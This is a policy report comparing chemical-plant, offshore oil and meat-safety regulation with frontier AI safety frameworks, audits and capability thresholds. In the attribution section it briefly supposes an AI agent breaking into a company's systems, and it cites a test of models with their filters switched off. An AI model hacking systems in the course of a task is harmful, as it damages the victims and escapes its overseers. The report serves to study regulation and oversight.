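The EPA's case rests partly on cost. It estimates that the safer-technology duties would cost the 662 plants about $209 million a year, while accidents at those plants caused an average of $278 million a year in damage. The duties would have to prevent 75% of that damage to pay for themselves, and the EPA knows of no evidence that they would. But ten years of accidents may not include the kind of rare disaster that the rule is mainly meant to prevent. If there were a 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster on top of these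 accidents, the expected damage would rise by $100 million a year, and the duties would have to prevent only 55% of the total. The EPA's damage figure also leaves out some harms that the agency could not price.

The EPA wants to replace broad duties with a focus on plants that have accidents. The 2024 rule requires an outside audit after one accident, and one option in the proposal would require an audit only after two accidents in five years. Both triggers are based on actual harm. The EPA considers a past accident one of the best predictors of another, so this approach should find some badly run plants, but it would miss most of them. A plant with a 5% chance of an accident each year has only about a 2% chance of having two in five years. Even a one-accident trigger would identify only 23% of such plants in that time, and their audits would come after the first accident, however serious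 it was.

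## Safety cases in offshore oil and gas

An oil platform in British waters may operate only once a regulator has accepted its safety case. The case sets out the operator's evidence that it has found the ways the platform could cause a major accident and has reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. An American chemical plant, by contrast, can start work without a regulator approving its hazard analysis. Britain adopted the safety case system after a platform fire in 1988. The United States considered it after the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010 but settled for requiring operators to make safety plans.

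### Piper Alpha and the Cullen report

On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance. The night shift started the pump without knowing this, and the resulting leak led to fires and explosions that killed 167 people. Until then, government inspectors had mostly checked platforms against detailed rules. One had visited Piper Alpha the month before the disaster. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found such visits too superficial to test whether the platform was safe.

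The first of Cullen's 106 recommendations was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation (quoted in Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). The government accepted all 106 and made the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) responsible for regulating offshore safety (Barrell, 1992, *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*).

The new law took effect on 31 May 1993. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* reported that operators submitted 214 of 215 safety cases on time and the other a day late. Existing platforms kept working while HSE assessed the cases. *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (Baily, 1996) dates the end of the assessments to November 1995, so HSE must have assessed at least seven cases a month on average.

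Cullen recommended safety cases rather than a better set of detailed rules. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson, a former HSE regulator, defends safety cases, arguing that detailed rules could not have kept up with the technology and that even platforms that look similar usually differ in design and equipment. Coglianese and Lazer recommend management-based duties in these conditions. Wilkinson thinks detailed rules do work for American nuclear submarines, because one organisation runs a fleet with only a few classes of boat. Britain kept some prescriptive rules for platforms, as Cullen had advised.

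### What a safety case contains

The current law is *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015). It covers every installation in British waters, so an operator cannot avoid the duty to submit a safety case by staying just below a quantity threshold. The operator of a production platform must normally submit its case six months before starting work.

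The safety case must identify every hazard that could cause a major accident, assess how likely and how serious each accident would be, and explain the measures against it. It also describes the wells and equipment, the number of people on board, the refuge where they would shelter and their routes off the platform. The operator must show that its management system is adequate, including for contractors.

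An operator planning for a gas leak from a compressor, for example, might list a corroded pipe and a valve left open after maintenance as possible causes. Regular inspections and locks on the valves would make these less likely. Gas detectors, an automatic shutdown and a fire wall would limit the damage if gas leaked anyway. Hopkins (2012), in *Explaining "Safety Case"*, describes how companies can draw these causes and controls as a "bowtie" diagram, which an inspector can use on the platform to check that each control works.

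An independent verifier and the regulator both check the operator's work. The verifier examines the equipment that matters most for preventing major accidents, and the operator must record any reservations the verifier has. The operator chooses the verifier, which creates the same conflict of interest as a firm choosing its own auditor, but the regulator then makes its own assessment of the safety case.

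Once the regulator accepts the safety case, the operator must follow it or risk criminal prosecution. The operator must review the case at least every five years and get the regulator to accept any material change. The regulator can order revisions. If it does not accept the revised version, it can suspend the case, and the platform must then stop operating.

The regulations count a fire or gas release as a major accident if it had significant potential to kill or seriously injure someone, even if no one was hurt. Officials must judge an event on a normally unattended platform as if people had been there. California's loss-of-control clause, by contrast, requires an actual death or injury.

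### As low as reasonably practicable

British law requires operators to reduce risks to "as low as is reasonably practicable". Hopkins explains that, under the leading legal interpretation, a company must take an effective precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

Suppose a new fire wall would cost £3 million, last 20 years and halve the yearly chance of a fire that kills 50 people, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000:

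Expected lives saved = 50 × 0.0005 × 20 = 0.5

If the operator values a life at £2 million, the benefit is £1 million. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the wall because it costs three times as much. To reject it under the British standard, the operator would have to argue that a cost of three times the benefit is grossly disproportionate, and the standard sets no fixed ratio for that.

HSE at first favoured such calculations but has come to rely more on good industry practice. Following good practice helps an operator's case but does not guarantee that the operator has done enough. This approach is weak when a whole industry underestimates a risk, because its usual practice will be based on the same mistake.

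Hopkins uses the aftermath of the Texas City explosion to illustrate the value of a general duty. In 2009 OSHA proposed another $87 million in fines against BP, partly over relief valves that did not meet an industry standard. BP replied that the standard was only a recommended practice and that existing valves at most American refineries did not meet it either. Under the British duty, the argument would have been about whether better valves were reasonably practicable.

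### The American rule after Deepwater Horizon

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which regulated American offshore drilling, relied mainly on prescriptive rules. MMS's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems for Outer Continental Shelf Oil and Gas* (June 2009) proposed requiring operators to run a safety management system as well. The rule was not yet final when BP's Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers and causing the largest offshore oil spill in American history.

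BOEMRE, the agency that replaced MMS, issued the final rule, *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf*, in October 2010. The rule, known as SEMS, requires operators to analyse hazards, write safe procedures, train workers, investigate incidents and arrange audits. A presidential commission recommended going further by adopting something like the North Sea safety case, but the government did not do so.

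| | Britain | United States (SEMS) |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator must accept the plan before work starts | Yes | No |
| First required outside check | Before work starts | An audit within two years of starting the system |
| General duty to keep reducing risk | As low as reasonably practicable | None in the SEMS rule |

The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which now regulates offshore safety in the United States, gives operators 60 days after an audit to submit the report (BSEE, 2016). More than two years could therefore pass before officials saw an audit of a new system. MarineLink's *BSEE Cites 12 Operators for Neglecting SEMS Audits* (2013) reported that 12 operators had failed to show they had met even that deadline.

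BSEE's director defended the agency's light role, saying it would do "very few audits" itself because companies might otherwise leave safety to the government. CSB was unconvinced, and its 2016 report on Macondo criticised SEMS for having no goal-setting standard for reducing risk. A draft of the report found that a "culture of minimal regulatory compliance" continued in the Gulf of Mexico. In Claims Journal's *Oil & Gas Industry, Regulators Need to Partner to Make Offshore Drilling Safer* (2016), a CSB investigator said the worry was how to make companies do what they had put on paper.

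American officials approve individual drilling permits in advance, and they had approved BP's permit for Macondo. Prior approval is therefore not enough if officials check only whether an application meets the existing rules.

### Leaks and major accidents

Leaks of oil and gas are the best available warning of a disaster like Piper Alpha, because a single spark can ignite a large leak. The British figures below come from *Quarterly HCR Stats 2024 Q4* (2025) and *Quarterly HCR Stats 2025 Quarter 4* (2026), both published by OEUK, the industry's trade association. OEUK warns that the data are not validated.

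| Year | Minor | Significant | Major | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 64 | 21 | 0 | 85 |
| 2024 | 65 | 27 | 0 | 92 |
| 2025 | 48 | 19 | 0 | 67 |

The total fell by 27% in 2025, but three years are too few to establish a trend. If the true average were 23 significant leaks a year, chance alone would often produce years with 19 or 27. The categories also depend on judgement. Meeting minutes published by HSE (2025) record that some significant gas releases in 2024 received a lower rating because of where they happened or because they were unlikely to escalate.

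These figures have no baseline, so they cannot show what safety cases achieved. The data listed in HSE's *Offshore statistics* begin in 1992, four years after Piper Alpha and only a year before the new law. Leaks would also probably fall if a quarter of the platforms closed, even if the rest became no safer.

Comparing countries does not solve the problem. Norway's main leak indicator leaves out small leaks that the British total includes. In Offshore Engineer's *Safety case may be in store for US*, William Reilly, who co-chaired the presidential commission, said that the death rate in the Gulf of Mexico was five times the North Sea's and that the Gulf had had 79 losses of well control in ten years. The death rate favours the North Sea but, like BP's injury rate at Texas City, is a poor guide to the risk of explosions.

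Major accidents are too rare to settle the question. Norway's worst, the capsizing of the Alexander L. Kielland platform in 1980, killed 123 people. Norway, Britain and the United States have each avoided another disaster on the scale of their worst one, for about 46, 38 and 16 years respectively, under three different systems. Norway sets goals for companies and requires consent for major steps, but it has no formal safety case. If each country had a constant 2% chance of such a disaster every year, whatever its rules, the chances of these quiet periods would be:

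Norway: 0.98^46 ≈ 39%

Britain: 0.98^38 ≈ 46%

United States: 0.98^16 ≈ 72%

Britain changed much else after 1988, including its regulator and its rules on fires and platform design, so an improvement could not be attributed to safety cases alone. A 2006 study for HSE found no direct evidence that similar rules for onshore plants had reduced the risk of major accidents, and the researchers had not expected to be able to detect an effect on such rare events.

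HSE therefore relies largely on opinion. Burger (2019), in *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)*, reports that 20 of 21 industry respondents, 12 of 14 worker safety representatives and 13 of 14 inspectors called the safety case the most effective way to control major hazards. HSE concluded that the system was fit for purpose, but the samples were small and the respondents had built their careers around the system. Wilkinson cites slightly better evidence from a 2003 literature review, which found good support for the claim that safety cases improved how companies identified hazards. Some companies had never before examined their operations so systematically.

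### Paper safety and confirmation bias

Britain's best-known failed safety case was for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes the official review, which called the safety case "riddled with errors" and essentially a paperwork exercise that had missed the key dangers.

In testimony published in the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson describes a "paperwork culture" in which employees spend their time arguing that a system is safe instead of making it safe. She also warns of confirmation bias, since people whose job is to show that a platform is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is.

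Hopkins replies that no outside regulator had examined the Nimrod case, which the air force approved internally. Wilkinson also thinks the remedy for confirmation bias is rigorous challenge by a regulator. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept that bias is a credible risk but note that nobody has shown whether most other safety activities work either. Wilkinson rejects Leveson's claim that offshore oil had much higher accident rates under safety cases, because she gave no source and North Sea data do not support it. But his data start in the late 1990s, so they cannot show that safety cases made platforms safer.

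Even under a good regulator, some operators comply only on paper. Majid reports in *HSE highlights 'inadequate' offshore isolation practices* that 30% of the 477 scores HSE inspectors gave in 2024 were poor or worse. Many failures involved isolation, the safe sealing off of equipment before maintenance, and an inspector said people were not following the written procedures. Piper Alpha began with a similar failure. The 30% may be higher than the industry average because HSE inspects badly performing operators more often.

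Safety cases have also grown so long that they are harder to use. One company told Burger that "few people read" them. Rena Steinzor, an American law professor, objects that they are also secret. She told Hazards magazine that regulators should instead require the best available "failsafe" technology. But the blowout preventer at Macondo was meant to be such a device, and it failed. In 2014, Polson reported the CSB's finding that both drillers and regulators misunderstood the limits of blowout preventers.

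### Who has to prove what

If British officials cannot tell whether a new platform is safe enough, they can withhold acceptance of its safety case, and the platform cannot start operating. Under SEMS, by contrast, an operator can go ahead with a weak plan until an audit, an inspection or an accident reveals the problem. British officials can therefore stop a dangerous project before an accident or near miss occurs.

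A safety case regime works only if the regulator can recognise a weak argument and is willing to reject it. Hopkins says many governments have wrongly assumed that passing the law is enough. Inspectors must be able to argue with company engineers as equals, which means paying inspectors much more than regulators usually earn. The National Academies found the same difficulty among American pipeline inspectors. Britain recovers some of the cost by charging operators. When 320 installations moved to the 2015 rules, their operators paid about £2.6 million for the assessments, or roughly £8,000 per installation, on top of £43 million in their own costs.

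California's AI law lets a developer release a model without an official first accepting the developer's safety framework. Requiring acceptance would shift the burden of proof to the developer. It would also need officials who could judge evidence about a model's abilities and refuse a company that was ready to launch. Britain's six-month timetable suits long-lived oil platforms but would be hard to copy for an AI model, which its developer may replace within a year.

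## Hazard plans and Salmonella limits in meat plants

American meat plants, like oil platforms, must have written plans to control their hazards, but the government can also measure part of the result. Salmonella, a group of bacteria that cause food poisoning, is common enough on raw meat for inspectors to measure it at each plant. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) therefore required plants both to write plans and to stay within a Salmonella limit. Five years later a court ruled that the department could not close a plant for exceeding the limit.

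### The 1996 rule

In 1993, undercooked hamburgers from the restaurant chain Jack in the Box killed four children and made 732 other people ill, according to Daily Intake's *FSIS Reflects on 25 Years of HACCP* (2021). The cause was E. coli O157:H7, a dangerous strain of a common gut bacterium. At the time, the USDA's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) approved plants' production decisions. Its 1996 rule made plants responsible for their own controls, under a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP).

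A plant lists the hazards at each step of its process. It then chooses critical control points, which are steps where it can prevent or reduce a hazard, and sets a limit for each. Workers check that the process stays within the limit, correct any failure and keep records for inspectors. For example, a slaughter plant might spray carcasses with water that must be at least 80°C. If workers record 70°C one morning, the plant has to deal with that morning's carcasses as well as repair the heater.

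A plant must also validate its control points. FSIS's *Constituent Update* (2026) explains that validation requires scientific evidence that a method works and a demonstration that it works in that plant. The second requirement makes it harder for a plant to copy another company's plan.

HACCP is a management-based duty, which suits an industry whose plants differ in their animals, equipment and products. But FSIS (1996) wrote that it could not simply assume that plants' systems were producing safe meat, so it added two kinds of test. Slaughter plants test their own carcasses for ordinary E. coli, which is mostly harmless but indicates faecal contamination. Government inspectors test for Salmonella, at an estimated cost to the agency of about $2 million a year.

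### How a plant passes or fails

FSIS surveyed the country's meat and set each limit at the national average. These are four of them:

| Product | Limit (share of samples with Salmonella) | Samples in a set | Most positives allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer and heifer carcasses | 1.0% | 82 | 1 |
| Ground beef | 7.5% | 53 | 5 |
| Chicken carcasses | 20.0% | 51 | 12 |
| Ground turkey | 49.9% | 53 | 29 |

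A plant could comply with the rule even if half of its ground turkey contained Salmonella. The agency said that scientists could not yet identify a safe level, and it did not claim that its limits were safe. It wanted the worse plants to catch up with the average, and planned to lower the limits as the average improved.

Inspectors generally take at least one sample a day until the set is complete. A ground beef plant fails if more than five of its 53 samples test positive. After a first failure the plant must take corrective action, and after a second it must reassess its HACCP plan. After a third, FSIS would withdraw its inspectors, and a plant without inspectors cannot legally sell its meat.

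### How often the test misjudges a plant

Let p be the true share of a plant's ground beef that would test positive. If the samples are independent, the chance that the plant passes is:

P(pass) = the sum, for k = 0 to 5, of C(53, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(53 − k)

Here k is the number of positive samples, and C(53, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from the 53. The last column of the table below is the chance of failing, cubed.

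| True rate | Chance of passing one set | Chance of failing three sets in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 0.01% |
| 7.5% (the limit) | 80% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 56% | 8% |
| 15% | 17% | 56% |

FSIS chose the 80% deliberately. A plant exactly at the limit fails one set in five by bad luck, but it has less than a 1% chance of failing three in a row and losing its inspectors. Protecting such plants means that the test often passes plants over the limit. A plant at 10%, for example, is a third above the limit and passes more than half the time.

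The test is weaker where contamination is rarer. A plant at twice the limit would pass only about 1% of sets for chicken carcasses and 17% for ground beef, but 51% for steers and heifers. FSIS takes more samples of steers and heifers, but even 82 samples contain few positives when the limit is 1%. Using accident records to judge rare disasters has the same problem in a more severe form. An AI regulator could avoid it for some measures, such as how often a model complies with dangerous requests, because extra samples cost little.

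### The Supreme Beef case

Supreme Beef Processors, a Texas company that ground beef, failed its first set in the winter of 1998–99 with 47% of samples positive. It failed the second with 20.8% (11 of 53). A plant truly at the 7.5% limit would have at least that many positives only about once in 600 sets, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The company replied that its own tests of parallel samples had found exactly 7.5%. In October 1999, with the plant heading for a third failure, FSIS decided to withdraw its inspectors, and the company sued.

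The law allowed the USDA to act against meat prepared in insanitary conditions that may have "rendered" it injurious to health. In *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. United States Department of Agriculture*, Higginbotham (2001) wrote for a federal appeals court that "rendered" requires a harmful change inside the plant. The company said it had exceeded the Salmonella limit because it bought heavily contaminated beef trimmings, and the USDA did not dispute this. The Dallas Observer's *Sour Victory* reported that the plant was clean by all indications and that the USDA had approved the contaminated meat before the company bought it.

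The USDA argued that Salmonella was a proxy for poor controls. The court accepted that a high count could mean poor controls but said it could also mean that the raw meat was contaminated before it reached the plant, which the law did not let the USDA regulate in this way. The USDA also argued that grinding spreads Salmonella from contaminated meat to clean meat. But its inspectors tested only the finished product, so they could not tell how much of the contamination the plant had added. Salmonella also did not legally make raw meat injurious to health, because normal cooking kills it.

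The ruling against the outcome standard left room for rules that prescribe treatment. Higginbotham distinguished an earlier case in which a court had upheld a rule requiring fish smokers to heat their fish to prevent botulism. The bacteria might arrive with the fish, but the heating took place in the plant.

The court had ruled out closing a plant over its choice of raw material, a decision that fits poorly with the science. NACMCF's *Response to the Questions Posed by FSIS Regarding Performance Standards* (2002), written by an expert committee advising the government, found that choosing raw material carefully was the most effective control a grinder had.

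FSIS kept testing, and a plant that failed two sets of tests would now face an immediate in-depth review of its food safety system, according to Food Engineering's *USDA to continue testing for Salmonella*. A plant no longer had to meet the limit to stay open, but failing to meet it triggered closer inspection of the plant's HACCP plan.

### Who caused the contamination

Supreme Beef's complaint is an example of the attribution problem, which arises when a rule holds one firm to an outcome that other firms also affect. Suppose one grinder buys meat with a Salmonella rate of 2%, and careless work raises the rate to 6%. A second, careful grinder buys meat with a rate of 12% and sells it at the same rate. Only the careful grinder exceeds the limit, and it does so by a wide margin.

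Inspectors could test the meat when it arrives and again when it leaves, and judge each plant by the difference. This would be fairer, but it would take more samples, and the difference between two uncertain figures is more uncertain than either figure.

There is also a case for holding the second grinder responsible, since its meat makes customers ill whoever contaminated it. The grinder can change suppliers or write a Salmonella limit into its contracts, as FSIS suggested in 1996. That works if it has a choice of suppliers and enough business to make demands of them. A small grinder that depends on one large slaughterhouse may have neither.

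Attribution is likely to be harder for AI. If an agent breaks into a company's systems, the cause could lie with the original developer, a firm that fine-tuned the model, a customer who gave it passwords, or the victim's own poor security. Testing the model before and after fine-tuning would help to show what the fine-tuning had added, much like testing meat as it enters and leaves a plant. The Hugging Face attack was unusually easy to attribute because OpenAI had trained the models, switched off their filters and run the test itself.

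### The ban on E. coli O157:H7

FSIS has treated E. coli O157:H7 as an adulterant in raw ground beef since 1994, so nobody may sell such beef if it contains the strain. Cooking kills this strain too, but the 1993 outbreak showed that restaurants do not always cook hamburgers enough.

The ban on E. coli O157:H7 applies to the meat itself, so meat that tests positive is illegal whether the bacteria came from the grinder or from its supplier. This avoids the argument that won Supreme Beef its case. The Salmonella standard applied to the plant, and a positive test counted towards the plant's total but did not stop the sale of the batch it came from.

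A ban still depends on finding the bacteria. If one portion in 1,000 is contaminated, 60 random samples have about a 6% chance of including one:

1 − 0.999^60 ≈ 5.8%

In 1996 FSIS considered routine testing an impractical way to separate safe raw meat from unsafe meat. A ban on a rare hazard therefore depends mostly on plants' own controls, and a clean test is weak evidence that the meat is safe.

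### Test results and the naming of plants

The 1996 rule seems to have worked well at first. In *Producer Response to Public Disclosure of Food-Safety Information*, Ollinger and Bovay cite an estimate that it prevented 190,000 chicken-related Salmonella illnesses a year by 2000. But the share of chicken carcasses with Salmonella then rose to 14% by 2005, from 7% or 9% in 2000 (the article gives both figures), while the rates for ground beef and hogs fell by half or more.

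The design of the limit may explain part of this. Chicken plants could have up to 12 positive samples out of 51, and a plant below that limit gained nothing by improving further unless a customer demanded it. Ollinger and Bovay report that 40% of plants had no more than half the permitted number of positives, while another 40% failed to meet the standard. After the court's decision, a failing plant could expect more inspections but not closure.

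FSIS turned to publicly naming plants with worse Salmonella results. *Public Disclosure of Tests for Salmonella* (Ollinger, Wilkus and colleagues, 2017) explains that the agency had previously published results for the industry without identifying individual plants. In 2006 it sorted chicken plants into three categories and warned that it would favour publishing individual plants' results unless 90% of plants reached the best category, which allowed at most six positive tests. In March 2008 it began naming the plants in the other two categories. In 2011 it cut the number of positive tests allowed from 12 to five.

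Ollinger and Bovay studied 185 chicken plants from 2000 to 2010. The worst plants improved after the first warnings in 2003 and 2004, and all groups improved after the 2006 announcement. When FSIS began naming plants, mainly the better ones improved further. The threat of publicity may therefore have improved performance more than the publicity itself. Because FSIS inspects nearly every plant, the researchers had no comparison group and had to rely on the timing of the announcements. They controlled for news coverage, recalls and fixed differences between plants, but could not observe changes in what each plant's customers demanded.

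The 2017 report by Ollinger, Wilkus and colleagues covers the years up to 2014. According to its publisher, the USDA Economic Research Service, the share of chicken samples with Salmonella fell from about 14% to 2% after 2006, and three-quarters of the fall coincided with the disclosure policy and the stricter 2011 limit. In 2021, FSIS credited the 1996 rule with a 56% fall in Salmonella on chicken carcasses, according to National Law Review's *FSIS Reflects on 25 Years of HACCP*, but the 2017 report's findings make it hard to attribute that fall to the rule alone.

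A later study, *Shaming, stringency, and shirking* (Bovay 2022), found less favorable responses to limits, using results for individual carcasses from 1999 to 2017. FSIS tested one carcass a day for 51 operating days, so a plant could exceed its limit with weeks of testing left. For example, a plant with its 13th positive on day 30 had already failed, whatever the remaining 21 results were. The study found that plants' results got worse after they had crossed a threshold in this way, but not when crossing it meant that FSIS would publish their names.

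Plants also did about as well as they needed to. Between 2006 and 2008, when the best category allowed up to six positives, 21% of sets had five or six and only 8% had seven or eight. Inspectors chose carcasses at random, so a plant had to decide how hard to work on all of them and could not clean only the ones that would be tested, whereas Volkswagen's software could cut engine emissions just during tests.

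Bovay estimates that naming plants cut the rate of positive samples by about 55%. He also finds that the stricter limit of 2011 raised the overall rate by about 140%. Middling plants improved, but the worst plants got worse, perhaps because they saw no hope of reaching the new limit. The Economic Research Service's figure does not contradict that increase, since it combines the two policies and a large benefit from naming could hide some harm from the stricter limit. The increase cannot have lasted, because the rate in Bovay's data was down to 2.4% by 2015.

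California will not name developers in its summaries of AI incidents. The chicken results are a reason to name them, at least for measures that count the same thing at every firm. Naming might work less well for self-reported incidents, since the easiest way for a developer to look good would be to report fewer. Chicken plants could not do this because inspectors took the samples.

### Contamination and human illness

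The drop in human illness expected from having fewer contaminated chickens is hard to see in national figures. WATTAgNet's *Will tougher Salmonella standards for poultry reduce human illness* reports critics' argument that contamination had fallen by about 60% since HACCP began without any change in the rate of human Salmonella illness. FSIS replied in 2011 that an increase in illness from other foods could hide a decrease from one food.

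The arithmetic makes this reply plausible. The USDA attributes roughly 25% of foodborne Salmonella illness to poultry, according to PolicyRisk's *USDA Admits Defeat on Chicken Safety, Asks for Help* (2025). If poultry caused 60% fewer cases than before, the total would fall by:

60% × 25% = 15%

A 20% increase in cases from all other sources would cancel this out. But the critics may also be right that the tests measured the wrong thing. A sample counted as positive whether it had a few bacteria or millions, and whether or not the strain often makes people ill, so plants could reduce the number of positive samples without doing much about the most dangerous ones.

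FSIS also expected that controlling Salmonella would control other bacteria, but six years after the rule NACMCF was still asking for data to demonstrate it. The earlier prediction that a measured limit improves the measured result more than the rest of a firm's safety work may therefore still be right.

### The withdrawn Salmonella framework

In August 2024 FSIS proposed to regulate Salmonella in raw poultry more as it regulates E. coli O157:H7 in ground beef. Plants could not have sold chicken or turkey that met a new definition of adulterated, based on the amount and serotype, or strain, of Salmonella. CIDRAP's *USDA withdraws proposal to reduce Salmonella in poultry* gives the limit as 10 colony-forming units, roughly ten living bacteria, per gram. The proposal would have addressed two weaknesses of the old standard, which did not account for how dangerous the contamination was and applied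 to the plant instead of the meat.

FSIS withdrew the proposal on 25 April 2025. In its *Special Alert* (2025), the agency said that the public comments called for further consideration and that it would evaluate whether to update the existing standards. Super's *FSIS withdraws proposed Salmonella Framework* (2025) lists the agency's legal authority to set limits for finished products among the most disputed points. A similar question had decided the Supreme Beef case 24 years earlier.

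The agency has also delayed enforcement testing of raw breaded stuffed chicken, which customers often undercook because it looks ready to eat. It says its test produces false positives. The consumer group Consumer Reports calls the delay unfounded and wants to see the evidence, since the department had earlier judged the method adequate (Beach, 2026, *Consumer Reports wants USDA to release information about Salmonella testing for chicken*). PolicyRisk's *USDA Hits Pause on Chicken Salmonella Tests Over False Alarms* adds that the delay gives companies more time to reduce Salmonella in the chicken that goes into the product. The amount of Salmonella in that chicken again depends partly on what a plant buys.

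The existing standards remain in place, and in June 2026 FSIS was still publishing each poultry plant's category. That month it also announced a voluntary pilot. A plant can join by adding a validated control point for Salmonella to its HACCP plan or by "biomapping", measuring the amount of Salmonella at several points in its process. Biomapping could supply the information that inspectors lacked about Supreme Beef, because measurements taken early and late in the process can show where contamination increases.

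FSIS is also trying out a shorter period for judging plants, starting at 13 weeks instead of 52, ProFood World reports. Suppose inspectors take one sample a week and a plant's true rate jumps from 4% to 20%. After 13 weeks, the expected share of positives is 20% over the shorter period but only 8% over the full year, so the agency would notice the change much sooner. But a single positive out of 13 samples moves the result by almost eight percentage points, so more plants would look good or bad by chance. In August 2026 ProFood World described plans to shift testing towards the amount of Salmonella and its most dangerous strains, which the withdrawn framework would also have measured.

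## AI company safety frameworks and capability thresholds

California, Illinois and the EU all expect frontier AI developers to write a safety framework, a plan for finding and limiting catastrophic risk. The developer also decides in its framework how capable a model can become before it needs stronger safeguards. Frontier AI laws mostly leave both the plan and the threshold to the developer, whereas the USDA let meat plants write their own hazard plans but set the Salmonella limit itself.

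### What the laws require

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes and finds four duties in all of them. The developer writes a safety framework, assesses its models' risks, takes measures against them and publishes the framework, often with parts removed.

California's SB 53 requires a developer's safety framework to cover risk assessment, safeguards, cybersecurity and internal governance, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The developer must review the framework every year and must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with it. The developer can leave out trade secrets and details whose disclosure would weaken security.

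A developer that signs the EU's Code of Practice commits to setting its own measurable risk levels, stating in advance which it considers acceptable, and checking each model against them.

| | California SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the safety framework | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Harms covered | Mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage | Also large-scale manipulation and violations of rights | Mass casualties or very large damage |
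| Outside assessment | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one | Expected, with exceptions | Yearly audit from 2028 |

Outside assessment has been the most disputed of these duties. CSIS reports that New York's legislators included it in the first version of the RAISE Act but removed it after fierce opposition. California's legislators added it to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. Illinois kept it, and its law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster.

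These are mainly management-based duties. None of the three sets a maximum score on a hacking test or a maximum chance of disaster. A developer can violate SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework or by lying about it, but having a dangerous model is not in itself a violation.

### Why planning duties might suit AI

Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails*, make the main academic case for this approach. Fixed rules, which they call guardrails, work when a regulator deals with similar products whose problems have known causes. General-purpose models have too many uses and change too quickly for such rules. A regulator could not list every harmful output in advance or monitor all of them from outside.

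Coglianese and Crum give the example of a ban on using race as a variable. A model could still discriminate by learning from zip codes, which correlate with race. A management-based duty, or leash, would instead require the developer to look for discrimination from any source, test for it, fix what it finds and repeat the process. They accept performance tests for AI with a narrow purpose, such as a car's braking system. They would also allow a few prescriptive rules, such as requiring a chatbot to give a crisis line number to anyone who asks about self-harm.

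Their argument for planning duties rests on the variety of AI's uses, from film recommendations to self-driving cars. It is weaker for frontier laws, which deal with a short list of extreme harms. A regulator could name "gives expert help with nerve agents" as an outcome to avoid, but could not easily measure how close a model is to that outcome. The case for planning duties in frontier AI therefore depends more on the difficulty of measurement than on the variety of uses.

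Coglianese and Crum also cite evidence that planning duties have worked, including a fall in illness after juice makers had to write food safety (HACCP) plans, and Bennear's study of toxic releases. Both examples involve harms that happen often enough to be counted.

The obvious objection is that firms write their own standard and judge whether they have met it. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) says the law "merely provides disclosure of intentions". Brookings is more positive because the yearly updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports keep developers accountable to the state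 after they publish their frameworks.

A law that holds developers to their own safety promises also rewards vague promises. Suppose one developer promises to delay any model that scores above 20% on a test of biological knowledge, and another promises only to "consider the results carefully". If both release a model that scores 25%, only the first has broken the law.

Coglianese and Crum share part of this worry. They warn that firms may just "go through the motions", and want regulators or third parties to audit them. For riskier systems, they suggest that a regulator could approve the firm's plan, as British officials do for oil platforms.

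### How much an audit can establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels, but could rule out significant deception by the company at the highest. The paper places the best current practice at level one and recommends level two as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It describes levels three and four as technically and organisationally out of reach for now.

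If that is still true in 2028, the Illinois audits will catch careless developers more reliably than dishonest ones. Illinois also requires only one audit a year, which is a problem because, as Brundage and colleagues note, changes to a system can make an audit's findings misleading within days or weeks. They recommend extra reviews after major releases and serious incidents, along with automated monitoring.

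The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors to accounting firms. One problem with this model is that companies choose and pay their accountants. Brundage and colleagues want rules to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a body to supervise AI auditors, like the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

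### Thresholds in three company frameworks

The largest developers build their frameworks around capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which stronger safeguards are meant to apply. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model has "High" capability if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and it then needs safeguards before release. Models that could open up new routes have "Critical" capability and need safeguards while still in development. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. SB 53 sets a much lower threshold for catastrophic risk, at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

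The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework sets thresholds called critical capability levels, including one for harmful manipulation. The company runs tests intended to give warning before a model reaches one of these levels. If a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model.

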